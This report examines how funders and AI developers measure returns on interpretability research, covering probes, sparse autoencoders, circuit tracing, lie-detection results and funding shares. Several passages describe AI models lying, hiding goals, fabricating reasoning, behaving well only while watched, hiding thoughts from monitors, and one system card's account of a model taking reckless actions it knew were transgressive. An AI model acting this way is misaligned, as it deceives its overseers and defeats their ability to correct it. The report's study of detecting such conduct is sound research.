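# How Funders and AI Developers Assess Returns on Interpretability Investment

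## What interpretability funding pays for and what counts as a return

Interpretability is research that explains, predicts or changes an AI model's behaviour by examining its internal workings. A language model is a neural network with billions of numerical weights. Developers design the training process that sets these weights, but nobody chooses the weights themselves. When the model handles a question, it computes more numbers, called activations, which interpretability researchers try to read. Researchers in the most ambitious branch, mechanistic interpretability, try to reverse-engineer the computation into parts that people can understand.

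Interpretability research takes money, skilled staff and computing power that could go to other AI safety work. Foundations, AI companies and governments pay for it mostly in the hope of catching or preventing dangerous behaviour. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that many researchers assume mechanistic understanding leads directly to safer systems, but that this assumption is largely untested. So anyone deciding how much to spend needs to know what the money buys and what would count as a return.

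### One question, several methods

A user tells a medical chatbot that he passed out at home for a few seconds that morning, and it tells him to go to hospital. When he objects that it's probably just stress, the chatbot agrees that he can rest. Barez and colleagues use this exchange to illustrate one method, but it also raises the more basic question of whether the model had the right answer when it gave the wrong one. Better training data might fix the error if the model lacked the medical knowledge, but more medical data won't help if it had the knowledge and gave the wrong answer anyway.

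*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) adopts a common definition of lying as making a false statement while believing it to be false. The belief condition is hard to apply to models. A model that has learned to say the sky is green is not lying if it has come to "believe" it (to hold that information internally, in whatever sense a network does), or if it produces the sentence as a reflex.

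An investigator can start with black-box methods, which use only a model's inputs and outputs. One is to ask the same question many times and see whether the right answer ever appears. Another is to give the transcript, including any reasoning the model wrote down (its chain of thought), to a second model to judge. A third is to show the chatbot its own answer as if another model had written it and ask for a grade. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, tried this on Chinese models that give false answers about subjects such as the Tiananmen protests but occasionally answer correctly. Self-grading worked nearly as well as grading by an uncensored model.

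White-box methods use the weights or activations. The simplest is the probe, a small classifier that researchers train on activations to detect one property. Casademunt and colleagues used 306 pairs of short exchanges. In a typical pair the user asks for accurate information in one version and false information in the other, while the reply is word for word the same: the world's largest mammal is the blue whale. Since the words match, the classifier can only learn from the activations. It computes a score

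p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)),

where h is the list of activations and training sets w and b. The researchers then choose a threshold that only 1% of ordinary answers exceed. On the chatbot, they would check whether "you can just rest" exceeds it. One might worry that such a probe picks up the trace of an instruction to deceive, which isn't quite the same thing as a lie. It carried over to the censored answers anyway, nearly matching self-grading on one model and falling short of it on the other, at lower cost.

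A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can reveal things that investigators did not think to look for, which a probe cannot. It is a network that learns to rewrite activations as a combination of a few "features" out of a very large set, and people or other models then name each feature from the texts that activate it. An investigator studying the chatbot would list the features active when it gives way, and might find one for urgent symptoms and another for placating the user. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how the company trained a version of its model Claude to pursue a hidden goal, and how researchers found features for that goal although the model tended not to reveal it when asked. But Casademunt and colleagues found no evidence that an SAE helped with the censored models; most of the features they examined merely tracked particular words. Even a feature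 with a sensible name may play no part in producing the answer.

Circuit tracing links features into a chain of cause and effect. When Claude is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it activates features for Texas and then for Austin. When Anthropic's researchers swapped in the features for California, the answer changed to Sacramento. In a case closer to the chatbot's, they gave Claude a hard mathematics problem with a wrong hint, and the trace showed that it worked backwards from the hint to invent the intermediate steps. A trace of the medical exchange could in principle show whether the reassurance came from the symptoms or from the user's objection. Of all these methods, circuit tracing comes closest to showing whether the chatbot acted knowingly. But understanding a prompt of a few dozen words took a few hours of human effort, and the method captured only a fraction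 of the computation.

Barez and colleagues describe how to change the chatbot's behaviour by steering. Researchers write pairs of statements, one holding to a medical assessment under pressure and one abandoning it, record the activations for each, and average the differences into a single vector v. While the model runs, they replace its activation h with h + αv, where α sets the strength. If the chatbot now sticks to its advice, it presumably had the knowledge all along. But too large an α damages the model. In earlier experiments with SAE features, Anthropic found that general ability fell sharply outside a range of −5 to 5. A written instruction to stand firm costs almost nothing, and according to Barez and colleagues, prompting often outperforms white-box methods.

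That instruction is the baseline, the best simpler or cheaper method that a new one has to beat. Cooney and colleagues made this kind of comparison for lie detection. They report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers accepted, so chance is 0.5. When prompts told models to lie, two kinds of probe and a classifier that uses only output probabilities scored between 0.81 and 0.85. On models trained to conceal something, the better probe fell to 0.65, and the other probe and the classifier fell to about 0.5. A judge reading the chain of thought scored 0.82.

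It is easy to read too much into that last number, because the researchers kept only cases where the written reasoning revealed the hidden belief. They acknowledge that this favours a judge that reads the reasoning. Black-box detectors also struggle with unfamiliar lies. Anthropic trained models to classify their own lies and found that detection worked well on familiar types and much less well on new ones, though prompting a larger model often did better. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Deception Team at FAR.AI, 2026) argues that black-box monitoring has structural limits and that white-box methods are more promising, but the evidence so far doesn't settle the question.

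### Who decides, and with what

Philanthropic funders give money to outside researchers, often through a request for proposals (RFP), a public call that says what research they will pay for and how they will judge applications. In its *TAIS RFP* (2025), Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, listed 21 areas of technical AI safety research, starred its favourites and warned applicants of a high bar for others. Programme officers, who run a funder's grants in one field, read the proposals and can also seek out researchers themselves. Funders can also pay for contests, as Schmidt Sciences did with a lie-detection contest in which EleutherAI, a research group, competed against 18 other teams using both black-box and white-box detectors.

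A developer such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind invests in interpretability mostly by assigning staff and computing power to it. Those people and chips could otherwise go to other safety work or to building the next model. The developer doesn't need to issue a public call for proposals, and outsiders may learn of the choice only when a team announces new priorities. Developers sometimes also fund outside researchers, as foundations do. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offered them up to $50,000 each in credits for its Tinker service.

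Governments can use public budgets to fund an institute with its own scientists, or a research programme that makes grants to universities and companies. They usually set the total before choosing projects, and officials have to account for the spending afterwards. Cooney and colleagues did their work at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models and so has a direct interest in whether models' self-reports can be trusted.

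### Five kinds of return

"Return" can mean at least five things in this field, and evidence for one often doesn't support another. A funder could name a payoff metric for any of them in advance, meaning a quantity that would show whether the money had achieved its purpose.

The most direct return is a tool that somebody uses in training a model, monitoring it or deciding whether to release it. A good research score isn't enough, because a buyer needs to know how many cases the tool will catch and how many false alarms it will raise far more than its score. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deceptive behaviour by AI agents, a probe for falsification reached an AUROC of 0.979, meaning it would rank a random positive case above a random negative one about 98% of the time. With the threshold set to allow 2% false alarms, it caught 56.8% of the deceptive runs, and at 1% it caught 18.9%.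 If a chatbot gave 10,000 consultations, 100 of them knowingly false, and the same rates applied to each consultation, the probe would catch about 57 false consultations and wrongly flag 198 honest ones at the 2% setting. At the 1% setting, it would catch about 19 and wrongly flag 99.

Even a tool in regular use may not change any decisions. Anthropic tried SAE features and other interpretability methods as practical tools in a pre-release assessment in February 2026. In June, its system card for Claude Mythos 5, the document describing the model's safety tests, reported interpretability evidence that the model was aware its reckless actions were transgressive while it carried them out. But when Anthropic decided in April not to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available, it cited the large increase in capabilities. To show that a tool was useful in a release decision, one would want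 a decision that came out differently because of the interpretability result, on a point the best black-box test had left open.

Knowledge that changes other alignment work is a return even if it never leads to a tool. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review written on behalf of Schmidt Sciences, defines understanding a network's decisions as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve some other practical goal. This definition is useful because it excludes elegant explanations that help nobody do anything. The sign of such a return is another team changing its training method, test or research plan because of a finding. Negative results also count. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of models that researchers had built to lie and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs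 they were supposedly lying about. They also found a calibration error in an earlier probe study, and correcting it cut the detection rate from at least 96% to 73.2%. If other groups build better test models as a result, those findings will count as a return, even though they have not yet made any chatbot safer.

Interpretability funding can also pay for the option to use a method later. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much more capable than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. If that continues, a judge that reads the reasoning will have less to read, and a working probe would be worth having in reserve. To show that the option exists, researchers would need a method that works without the written reasoning and keeps working as models improve. Cooney and colleagues found some encouraging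 evidence across 31 models, where all four of their detectors did better on more capable models, but only for lies that a prompt had asked for. The option could also lose its value, as Barez and colleagues note that better training may remove the failures that now call for examining a model's internals. This return is the easiest to claim because its use can always be postponed, so a funder would do well to ask what event would cause anyone to use the method.

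Trained people are also a return. Casademunt and colleagues did their study within MATS, a programme that trains new AI safety researchers. *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (Garg, 2026) counts the research themes offered at MATS and three similar programmes, and treats each project as a bet. These counts show what the programmes invest in. Measuring the return would require following participants for some years, seeing what useful safety work they did in interpretability or elsewhere, and estimating how many would have done it without the programme.

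Finally, interpretability may give a developer a commercial advantage, as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested in a 2025 essay. A cheap probe might replace an expensive judge model, or a hospital might prefer a chatbot whose advice it can check. Lower running costs or new contracts would be evidence of a commercial return, but not of greater public safety. A philanthropist has little reason to pay for something a company would buy for itself.

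### Average and marginal return

Suppose all of these returns came in a single unit, say serious faults caught before a model's release. The figures below are invented.

| | Spent so far | Faults caught so far | Average per $1m | Faults the next $10m would catch | Marginal per $1m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | $20m | 120 | 6 | 10 | 1 |
| Black-box testing | $20m | 60 | 3 | 25 | 2.5 |

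The average return is the total benefit so far divided by total spending. The marginal return is the extra benefit divided by the extra spending, and only the marginal return matters for deciding what to fund next. Interpretability's average return is twice that of black-box testing, but the next $10m should still go to black-box testing, where it would catch 15 more faults.

A successful field can easily end up in the top row. Funders tend to back its best projects first, and experienced supervisors are scarce. Success also attracts other funders, so a new grant may pay for work that a developer would have funded anyway.

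A field with a poor average record could still deserve the next dollar if that dollar would make its methods reliable enough for an important use. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a "weak hope" for lie detectors, as one auditing tool among many, from a "strong hope" that they will support high-confidence claims about what a model believes. A moderate signal is already useful for the weak hope, and each improvement adds a little value. But a detector may have almost no value for the strong hope until it becomes very reliable, at which point it would have a great deal. Cooney and colleagues judge the strong hope to be well out of reach for current methods.

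Barez and colleagues recommend that before putting large sums into mechanistic interpretability, investors estimate how much the marginal spending would improve safety compared with other uses of the same resources. Cooney and colleagues make a rough comparison like this within their own speciality. They reason that better test models with deeper hidden behaviours would help many auditing techniques at once, while a lie-detection project would help only lie detection, so building the test models may be the better marginal investment.

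## How to measure interpretability's share of safety spending

Before comparing the next dollar for interpretability with the next dollar for black-box testing, an investor needs to know how the present dollars divide. The calculation looks trivial:

share = (resources for interpretability) / (resources for all safety work).

To calculate interpretability's share of safety spending, someone has to decide which projects count as interpretability, which count as safety, and whether to measure dollars, people, papers or computing power. Depending on those decisions, the same $5 million of research can come out as 3% of a funder's safety spending or more than half of it.

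### Which projects count

The narrowest count includes only mechanistic interpretability. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024), written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, used that category when it sorted developers' papers. It defined mechanistic interpretability as developing tools that turn a model's weights into human concepts describing its beliefs and reasoning. A separate category, "honest AI", covered work on getting models to communicate their beliefs accurately. Each paper got only one category, so classifying a paper on lie-detecting probes, which could reasonably go in either, required a judgment call.

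A wider count includes people who use the same tools without trying to reverse-engineer models. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, an annual catalogue of research agendas, has an entry for "pragmatic interpretability", which applies light tools such as probes and steering to concrete safety problems. Researchers check progress on proxy tasks, measurable tasks on today's models that stand in for a future safety goal. A funder who counts only mechanistic work would probably leave most of this out, although it fits the broad definition of interpretability.

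Mixed projects are even harder to classify. *Did you lie?*, a lie-detection study by Cooney and colleagues, tested both white-box and black-box methods. If it had cost $1 million (an invented figure), one accountant might count the whole sum as interpretability spending, another might count half, and a third might count nothing because the study's purpose was auditing. The title would not help someone classify the study from a list of grant names.

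### One funder's dollars in 2024

In *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*, published in October 2024, Thomas Barnes (2024) sorted Open Philanthropy's grants mostly by name. He downloaded the funder's public list, kept the grants filed under "Potential Risks from Advanced AI", removed the policy grants and assigned the rest to research areas. The work took a few hours, and he warns that the result contains errors.

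Barnes counted $28 million for technical safety in 2024. Evaluations and benchmarks, which measure what models can do, took 68% of it, or about $19 million. The remaining $9 million covered interpretability, robustness, value alignment, forecasting, field-building and other approaches, so interpretability's share must have been below 32%.

Evaluations received a large share because most of those grants came out of a single request for proposals on benchmarks for language models. In its review of the year, Open Philanthropy put its spending on benchmarks for AI agents at roughly $25 million, so Barnes's figure of $19 million by October looks about right.

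By his figures, funding for everything except evaluations fell 83% in two years, from $62.1 million in 2022 to $43.4 million in 2023 and a projected $10.8 million for the whole of 2024. These totals don't show whether funding for interpretability fell. If interpretability had received $5 million every year, its share of the non-evaluation money would have risen from 8% in 2022 to 46% in 2024.

Barnes was more concerned about the balance between what he called "direct" work, meant to improve safety today, and "investment", meant to bring benefits later. He put interpretability in the first group and evaluations in the second, and worried that the world would learn a great deal from evaluations about how dangerous systems emerge, but that evaluations would not stop anyone from building them. The labels are debatable, since a benchmark that a developer uses next month is useful sooner than an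 interpretability method that a funder supports as an option for the future. They also describe what a grant is for, so a grant can count as "direct" even if it has improved nothing.

### The same year, six times larger

In 2026 the funder, by then renamed Coefficient Giving, reported in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that it had committed a total of $168 million in 2024 to technical AI safety, security and field-building (training people and building up organisations).

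Part of the gap comes from scope. Barnes's list included some field-building, but Open Philanthropy also had a separate team for building capacity against global catastrophic risks, and his filter presumably missed its grants. The public database was also incomplete. As Open Philanthropy explained, the database generally left out money that other donors gave on Open Philanthropy's advice, and outside donors accounted for about 15% of the funds it raised or directed across all causes in 2024. Barnes also stopped counting in October. It is unclear how much of the $140 million difference each of these factors explains.

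Here is what the choice of total does to a hypothetical interpretability portfolio of $5 million:

| Total underneath | Amount | Interpretability's share |
|---|---|---|
| Barnes's count, without evaluations | $9m | 56% |
| Barnes's count | $28m | 18% |
| Coefficient Giving's total | $168m | 3% |

These shares are all valid, but they suit different purposes. Someone weighing interpretability against benchmarks would want the 18%, while someone asking how much of the funder's whole safety effort goes to interpretability would want a figure based on the $168 million. The 3% is probably too low for that second purpose, because its denominator includes field-building while its numerator leaves out the field-building that supported interpretability. Open Philanthropy noted that graduates of MATS and other training programmes it funded had contributed to interpretability, among other areas. If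 $10 million of the field-building money had gone to training interpretability researchers, the share would be 9%.

### What the funders' totals cover

A share from 2024 is also a poor guide to 2026, because the totals have grown quickly. Coefficient Giving committed $351 million in 2025 and expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. Even if interpretability grants had grown fivefold since 2024, the field's share would have fallen.

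Many of these commitments run for several years. Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, received a renewal of $68 million over three years. An analyst can count all of it in 2026 or spread it out at about $23 million a year. Redwood Research, a safety laboratory, is due to get more than $70 million over two years. Neither grant is mainly for interpretability, so counting both in full in 2026 makes interpretability's share look smaller that year and larger afterwards.

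AI developers also pay into a joint fund, the AI Safety Fund, which began in late 2023 with over $10 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropies. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 projects, chosen from more than 100 proposals, that received a total of over $5 million. None of the project titles mentions interpretability, and one project is about black-box monitors for scheming agents. But the fund had asked for proposals on biosecurity, cybersecurity, agent evaluation and synthetic content, so the list doesn't show that it rejected interpretability proposals.

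| Funder and period | Amount | What the amount covers | Interpretability's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, 2024 (Barnes) | $28m | Technical safety grants in the public database | Below 32% |
| Coefficient Giving, 2024 | $168m | Technical safety, security and field-building | Not separated |
| Coefficient Giving, 2025 | $351m | Same | Not separated |
| Coefficient Giving, 2026 | Over $1bn expected | Same | Not separated |
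| AI Safety Fund, 11 grants | Over $5m | Biosecurity, cybersecurity, agent evaluation, synthetic content | No project names it |

Coefficient Giving treats its dollar totals as a proxy for how many good opportunities it is finding. It says its goal is progress on the problems, but it gives no measure of that progress alongside the totals.

### The $160 million grant to Resolution

A single grant can now change the share substantially. Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to a new nonprofit led by Geoffrey Irving, previously chief scientist at the UK's AI Security Institute. According to Resolution, $108 million is a base and the other $52 million depends on hiring success and computing needs. A small part of the base is meant for other alignment researchers and shared infrastructure.

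Those conditions would stop the money from piling up in an organisation that couldn't hire. But they concern what goes into the research, and as described, none of them makes the $52 million depend on a research result.

There is a case for counting this as an interpretability grant. Resolution was founded with help from researchers at Timaeus, which studies how neural networks learn, using a branch of mathematics called singular learning theory. Stephen McAleese classified Timaeus as an interpretability organisation in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025). Resolution's own areas of interest include "heuristic arguments", which include a mechanistic understanding of what models know, and "personas", the study of simple structure underlying a model's behaviour.

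But the other founders come from the AI Security Institute's alignment team, and much of the agenda has little to do with reading a model's internals. That part includes game theory and scalable oversight, or ways to supervise models on tasks that people cannot easily check. One such method is debate, in which two AI systems argue and a judge decides between them. Resolution wants mathematical and scientific reasons to expect that a model that behaves well in testing will also behave well elsewhere. Interpretability could contribute to that, but its share of the budget is not yet known because the final list of research areas depends on which directors join.

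To see how much this matters, suppose Coefficient Giving commits exactly $1 billion in 2026, including the whole Resolution grant, and $50 million of the rest goes to interpretability. Both figures are for illustration.

| Treatment of the Resolution grant | Interpretability | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it out altogether | $50m | $840m | 6% |
| Count it as other safety work | $50m | $1,000m | 5% |
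| Count 10–20% of it as interpretability | $66m–$82m | $1,000m | 7–8% |
| Count only the base, all as interpretability | $158m | $948m | 17% |
| Count all of it as interpretability | $210m | $1,000m | 21% |

The 10–20% figure is a rough guess from staff numbers. McAleese counted eight people at Timaeus, and Resolution wants 40 to 80 staff within two years. If all eight moved to Resolution and worked only on interpretability, they would make up 10–20% of its staff. This seems more sensible than counting the entire grant as interpretability because of one founding group, but it assumes that Resolution spends the same amount per person, including computing, in every research area. Until Resolution publishes a budget by research area, it is best to report interpretability's share of safety spending both with and without the grant.

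### Counting people

Counting staff avoids the problem of multi-year grants and includes developers, whose safety research never appears in a grants database. McAleese listed technical AI safety organisations as of 2025, gave each a research category and estimated its staff in full-time equivalents (FTEs), so that two half-time researchers count as one. The active organisations had 604 FTEs. McAleese labelled ten of them "interpretability", and these had 122 FTEs, or 20% of the total. McAleese also counted about 500 people in policy, governance and other non-technical work. Including them in the total lowers interpretability's share to 11%.

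The weak point is that each organisation gets a single label. Anthropic's 40 FTEs, almost a third of the interpretability total, all count as interpretability, although some of the company's staff work on other alignment problems. Google DeepMind's 30 all count as miscellaneous research, although McAleese says he meant to include its mechanistic interpretability team. Removing Anthropic's staff from the interpretability count, but not from the overall total, lowers the share from 20% to 14%, while counting some of DeepMind's staff as interpretability would raise it. These errors may partly cancel, but there is no particular reason to expect them to cancel exactly.

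The staff numbers are rough estimates. McAleese looked at team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work, then made what he calls an intuitive guess. One reader thought that DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people. Another noticed that McAleese's revised estimates for past years were always higher than the old ones, and inferred that the current count might be too low by 50–100%. An undercount spread evenly across the field would not change interpretability's share, but the people most likely to be missing are those who work on safety some of the time inside large companies, and outsiders don't know how many of them do interpretability.

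Counting the people associated with an agenda wouldn't solve this. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* lists Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, and the philosopher David Chalmers under pragmatic interpretability, though neither is a full-time interpretability researcher. The reviewers also say they spent only about two hours on each entry.

Headcount and funding can also change at different rates. Coefficient Giving has been encouraging grantees to ask for more computing power and higher salaries, so a team's funding can double while its headcount stays the same. If interpretability teams need less computing power than others, their share of funding will fall even if their share of staff doesn't change.

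### Counting papers

Delaney and colleagues collected 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They searched the companies' websites and a preprint server, and counted a paper if it appeared on a company's site or if its first author worked for one of the companies. Nineteen papers, or 24%, were on mechanistic interpretability, second only to the 31 on methods for improving human feedback. Ten were on robustness and nine on safety evaluations.

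That 24% probably overstates interpretability's share of the companies' safety effort. Delaney and colleagues point out that publishing mechanistic interpretability research raises relatively few concerns, whereas some research on defending models against attack is better kept from attackers. They also left out anything a company shared in a form other than a paper. The count ends in mid-2024, so it can't show what developers prefer today.

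At the start of December 2026, Anthropic's *Research* page listed 35 posts by its Interpretability team, 50 by Alignment and 39 by the Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous capabilities. Interpretability had 28% of the posts by these three teams. The page also listed 108 posts under economics, engineering, societal impacts and science. If no post appears under two teams, interpretability's share of the whole page is 15%. The difference between this 28% and the earlier 24% doesn't show that interpretability grew, because the 24% is a share of three companies' papers, while the 28% is a share of one company's web posts, accumulated over several years.

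The same problem affects attempts to measure how much of a developer's research is about safety. In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Lennart Finke used a language model to classify 59 posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind by their titles. The share of Anthropic's posts classified as safety fell over time, which surprised him, but a reader pointed out that many of its safety posts appear only on a separate alignment site that he hadn't searched. Another reader objected that developers seldom publish the research that makes their best models more capable, so the total used to calculate safety's share omits much of their work.

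Finke acknowledges that his measurement may not reflect what he wanted to know. Among other problems, it gives every publication the same weight, whether it took a week or a year. A count of interpretability papers has the same problem. If one team published each small result separately while another put two years of work into a single paper, the first would appear to be doing far more research.

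### Computing power and company accounts

Developers know how they divide their computing power, and Anthropic has begun to publish some of this information. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed compute allocation as one of three things the public should be able to track, and gave a snapshot of the company's own allocation. Safety work took about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development from 13 to 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

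If all of Anthropic's interpretability research counts as safety work, then interpretability used at most 6% of research compute that week. But its share of safety compute could be anything from almost nothing to nearly all of it. The 6% figure also covers only one week, so one large experiment could shift it.

Computing power may be an especially bad measure of interpretability spending. Delaney and colleagues note that researchers can improve interpretability techniques without using the largest models. Much of the cost, as with circuit tracing, is human time. Measuring computing power would therefore understate spending on a team of expensive specialists that uses little of it.

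Anthropic's stock market listing made more of its accounts public. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the US securities regulator in October, describes the company as a public benefit corporation that must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the responsible development of AI. That duty affects how directors may weigh safety against profit, but it doesn't set a budget for safety or interpretability.

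The spending figures that commentators have drawn from Anthropic's S-1 filing are much too broad to measure interpretability's share of safety spending. *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the company-wide figure for the first half of the year. *AI: Anthropic's S-1* (Parekh, 2026) covers about $800 billion of computing commitments, which the filing breaks down by supplier. Readers can't tell from what Anthropic will pay Google how much of the hardware its interpretability team will use.

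Multiplying $8.945 billion by 6% does not give a reliable estimate of the half-year safety budget. The 6% applies to research and development in one week, while the dollar figure covers the whole company for six months, presumably including the computing power that answers customers' questions. The result, $537 million, also leaves out salaries. It could therefore be too high or too low, and it would still cover all safety work, not just interpretability.

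Developers could settle the question of interpretability's share by publishing how many of their safety researchers work on it, how much computing power those researchers use and what both cost, but they have not done so. Coefficient Giving would need to break down its annual totals by research area and split mixed grants, such as Resolution's, by percentage. Funders and developers could publish these figures without revealing research secrets, and a few years of figures based on the same definitions would show whether interpretability's share was rising or falling.

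## How Open Philanthropy's criteria changed from 2021 to 2025

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, explained its reasons for funding interpretability in two public calls for proposals. In 2021 it asked for progress towards understanding entire networks. By 2025 it most wanted researchers to put partial understanding to use and to check whether a simpler method would work better.

### The 2021 call

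Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment* listed interpretability as one of four research directions, alongside measuring risks, improving human feedback and making models truthful. Applicants could ask for up to $1 million over two years. They had to describe their planned steps, the outcome they hoped for, and how that outcome would help keep AI systems from taking control of the future away from people. Open Philanthropy promised to examine the last answer critically. On the application form, it didn't ask applicants to compare their method with a cheaper one or to name a result that would show the project had failed.

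Open Philanthropy left the interpretability criteria to Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic who had led much of the early work on reverse-engineering image models. Asya Bergal and Nick Beckstead, who ran the call, published his text as *Interpretability* (Bergal and Beckstead, 2021). Olah knew the open problems better than almost anyone, but he was also the best-known advocate of the approach he was setting criteria for.

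Olah wanted researchers to turn a network's weights into algorithms that people can read, so that auditors could catch safety problems nobody had thought to test for. His case depends on four premises:

1. Some dangerous behaviour will escape testing and human feedback.
2. Auditors who can read a network's algorithms will be able to catch it.
3. Researchers can turn trained networks into readable algorithms.
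4. They can eventually do this for the largest models.

The claim that testing isn't enough is the easiest part to defend. If a chatbot insults customers, testers will notice, and feedback can probably fix it. But a model that understands how its developers train it might behave well until it recognises that training is over, and more tests of the same kind wouldn't reveal this. Programmers face a milder version of the problem with ordinary software, and they deal with it partly by reading the code.

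Developers could also try to stop deception from arising. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie (2023) argued in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* that prevention looked more workable than using interpretability to audit models for deception, which he considered out of reach. Olah's argument suggests that someone would still have to check whether the prevention worked, and that a deceptive model might pass a check of its behaviour. That seems right, but it doesn't show that interpretability can supply the additional tool auditors need.

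### Would auditors catch the problem?

Olah's evidence came from CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text. Researchers had found neurons in it related to religion, mental health, pregnancy and several other personal characteristics, and could see how CLIP used some of them. One neuron for Asian culture raised the probability of the phrase "I feel pressured". Work on bias mostly covered a few categories such as race and gender, so examining the network revealed categories that testers might have missed. Still, the bias wasn't concealed, and an ordinary behavioural test could have measured it once somebody had thought of these categories.

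A model that conceals its reasoning would be harder to interpret. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who then ran the Alignment Research Center, raised this problem in *Comments on OpenPhil's Interpretability RFP* (2021), though he supported the call. He pointed out that if developers train a model until it no longer appears to think certain thoughts, the model will learn to hide them. He didn't know whether any interpretability method could withstand that pressure.

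He thought interpretability would be very useful anyway. Developers could get a warning before they started training against it, and many other uses would put less pressure on models to hide their thinking. A model might learn to disguise its thinking without such training, but he suspected that this would be extremely hard and that careful observers could see it happening. They could also learn a great deal from models too weak to disguise their thinking.

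Christiano supported interpretability mainly because a reasonably complete account of how a network was thinking could warn people if it was behaving well only because somebody was watching. He expected even partial understanding to help settle disputes about how models would behave in new situations. He also noted that many proposals for training safe AI needed interpretability to find inputs on which a model would behave badly, to keep it from becoming deceptive, or to learn what it knew so that people could judge its answers. He didn't know which of these proposals would work, but he took their common need for interpretability as a sign of its importance.

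This last argument is weaker than it looks, because ten proposals that need the same missing tool give researchers more reason to want it but don't make it any easier to build. Segerie went further and argued that even completely solving interpretability would leave the world in danger. Christiano had partly conceded this when he said a clear warning might or might not be enough for people to fix the problem.

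### What Olah counted as progress

Olah's text was unusually specific about what "fully reverse-engineering" a network would mean, and gave three possibilities. Researchers might have a theory of what every neuron does and show that, if their theories about the previous layer are correct, the weights produce each neuron's predicted behaviour. Or they might explain every weight. For example, in InceptionV1, an image classifier, the weights between a wheel detector and a car detector should be positive at the bottom and nowhere else, because cars have wheels at the bottom. Or they might write the weights by hand, without consulting the original, and produce a network that does the same thing.

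By 2021 researchers had roughly done all of this for InceptionV1's curve-detecting neurons. Olah estimated that about 30% of the network's neurons had been reverse-engineered. That percentage is the closest thing in the 2021 call to a payoff metric, since a funder could in principle pay for projects and watch it rise. But it measures understanding, and a network could be 90% understood with the dangerous part in the other 10%. It also counts every neuron equally, even though researchers naturally start with the easy ones.

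Christiano preferred to replace part of a network with an algorithm that people understand and check whether the network still works. Researchers studying curve detectors had tried this. When they switched the curve neurons off, accuracy fell by 3.3%, and their hand-written replacement recovered half of the loss. Christiano thought this was the right approach, but he doubted the result, partly because the sample was small. Switching neurons off might also be so disruptive that even a crude substitute would recover half the loss, and curve detectors might be among the easiest parts of any network to replace. He suggested that newcomers continue the work by building a replacement that performed at least as well as the original.

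Some neurons may have no readable meaning. Olah gave the example of an auditor who concludes that a model is biased because its "female" neuron excites a "nurse" neuron and inhibits a "doctor" neuron. But many neurons respond to several unrelated things, and if a "wheel/female/tree" neuron excites a "car/nurse/waterfall" neuron, it's much less clear what the auditor should conclude. Olah hoped that researchers could "unfold" a network into a larger one in which each part had one meaning, which is roughly what sparse autoencoders (SAEs) later attempted.

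Christiano was less hopeful that neurons would have simple explanations. He expected many to be complicated and involve unfamiliar concepts, but proposed that researchers could still write algorithms that they fully understood and that performed as well as the network. The goal could still be met this way, but an auditor would have to work through a very long algorithm instead of a short list of named parts.

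Then there is scale. The largest circuit that anyone had reverse-engineered had about 50,000 parameters. GPT-3, the leading language model of the time, has 175 billion, or 3.5 million times as many. Olah thought researchers might find structure that shrinks the problem. In the early layers of vision models, many circuits are copies of one another at different angles or sizes, and recognising this could simplify them by as much as 50 times. He also imagined a future success in which a model's social reasoning turns out to occupy 0.1% of it, so that auditors looking for manipulation can ignore the rest. If both savings applied to GPT-3, the auditors would have

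175 billion ÷ 50 ÷ 1,000 = 3.5 million

parameters left to understand, which is still 70 times the record.

Christiano thought it was too early to worry about whether interpretability methods would scale, because researchers almost never understood even a small piece of a network well. If they learned to do that, he thought they could probably automate the steps. He said he would change his mind if researchers came to understand many circuits but the work got no easier and they learned nothing general. A funder could check for that, but Christiano would have responded by turning researchers towards scalability, and Open Philanthropy didn't make this test a condition of anything.

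### Who received money after 2021

In April 2022 Open Philanthropy recommended $16.6 million for projects from the call, according to Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022). Good Ventures, the foundation that provides most of the money for Open Philanthropy's grants, listed 24 recipients by research direction but didn't give individual amounts. Six were listed under interpretability, including David Bau at Northeastern University and Yonatan Belinkov at the Technion. If all 24 had received equal amounts, interpretability would have received about $4 million.

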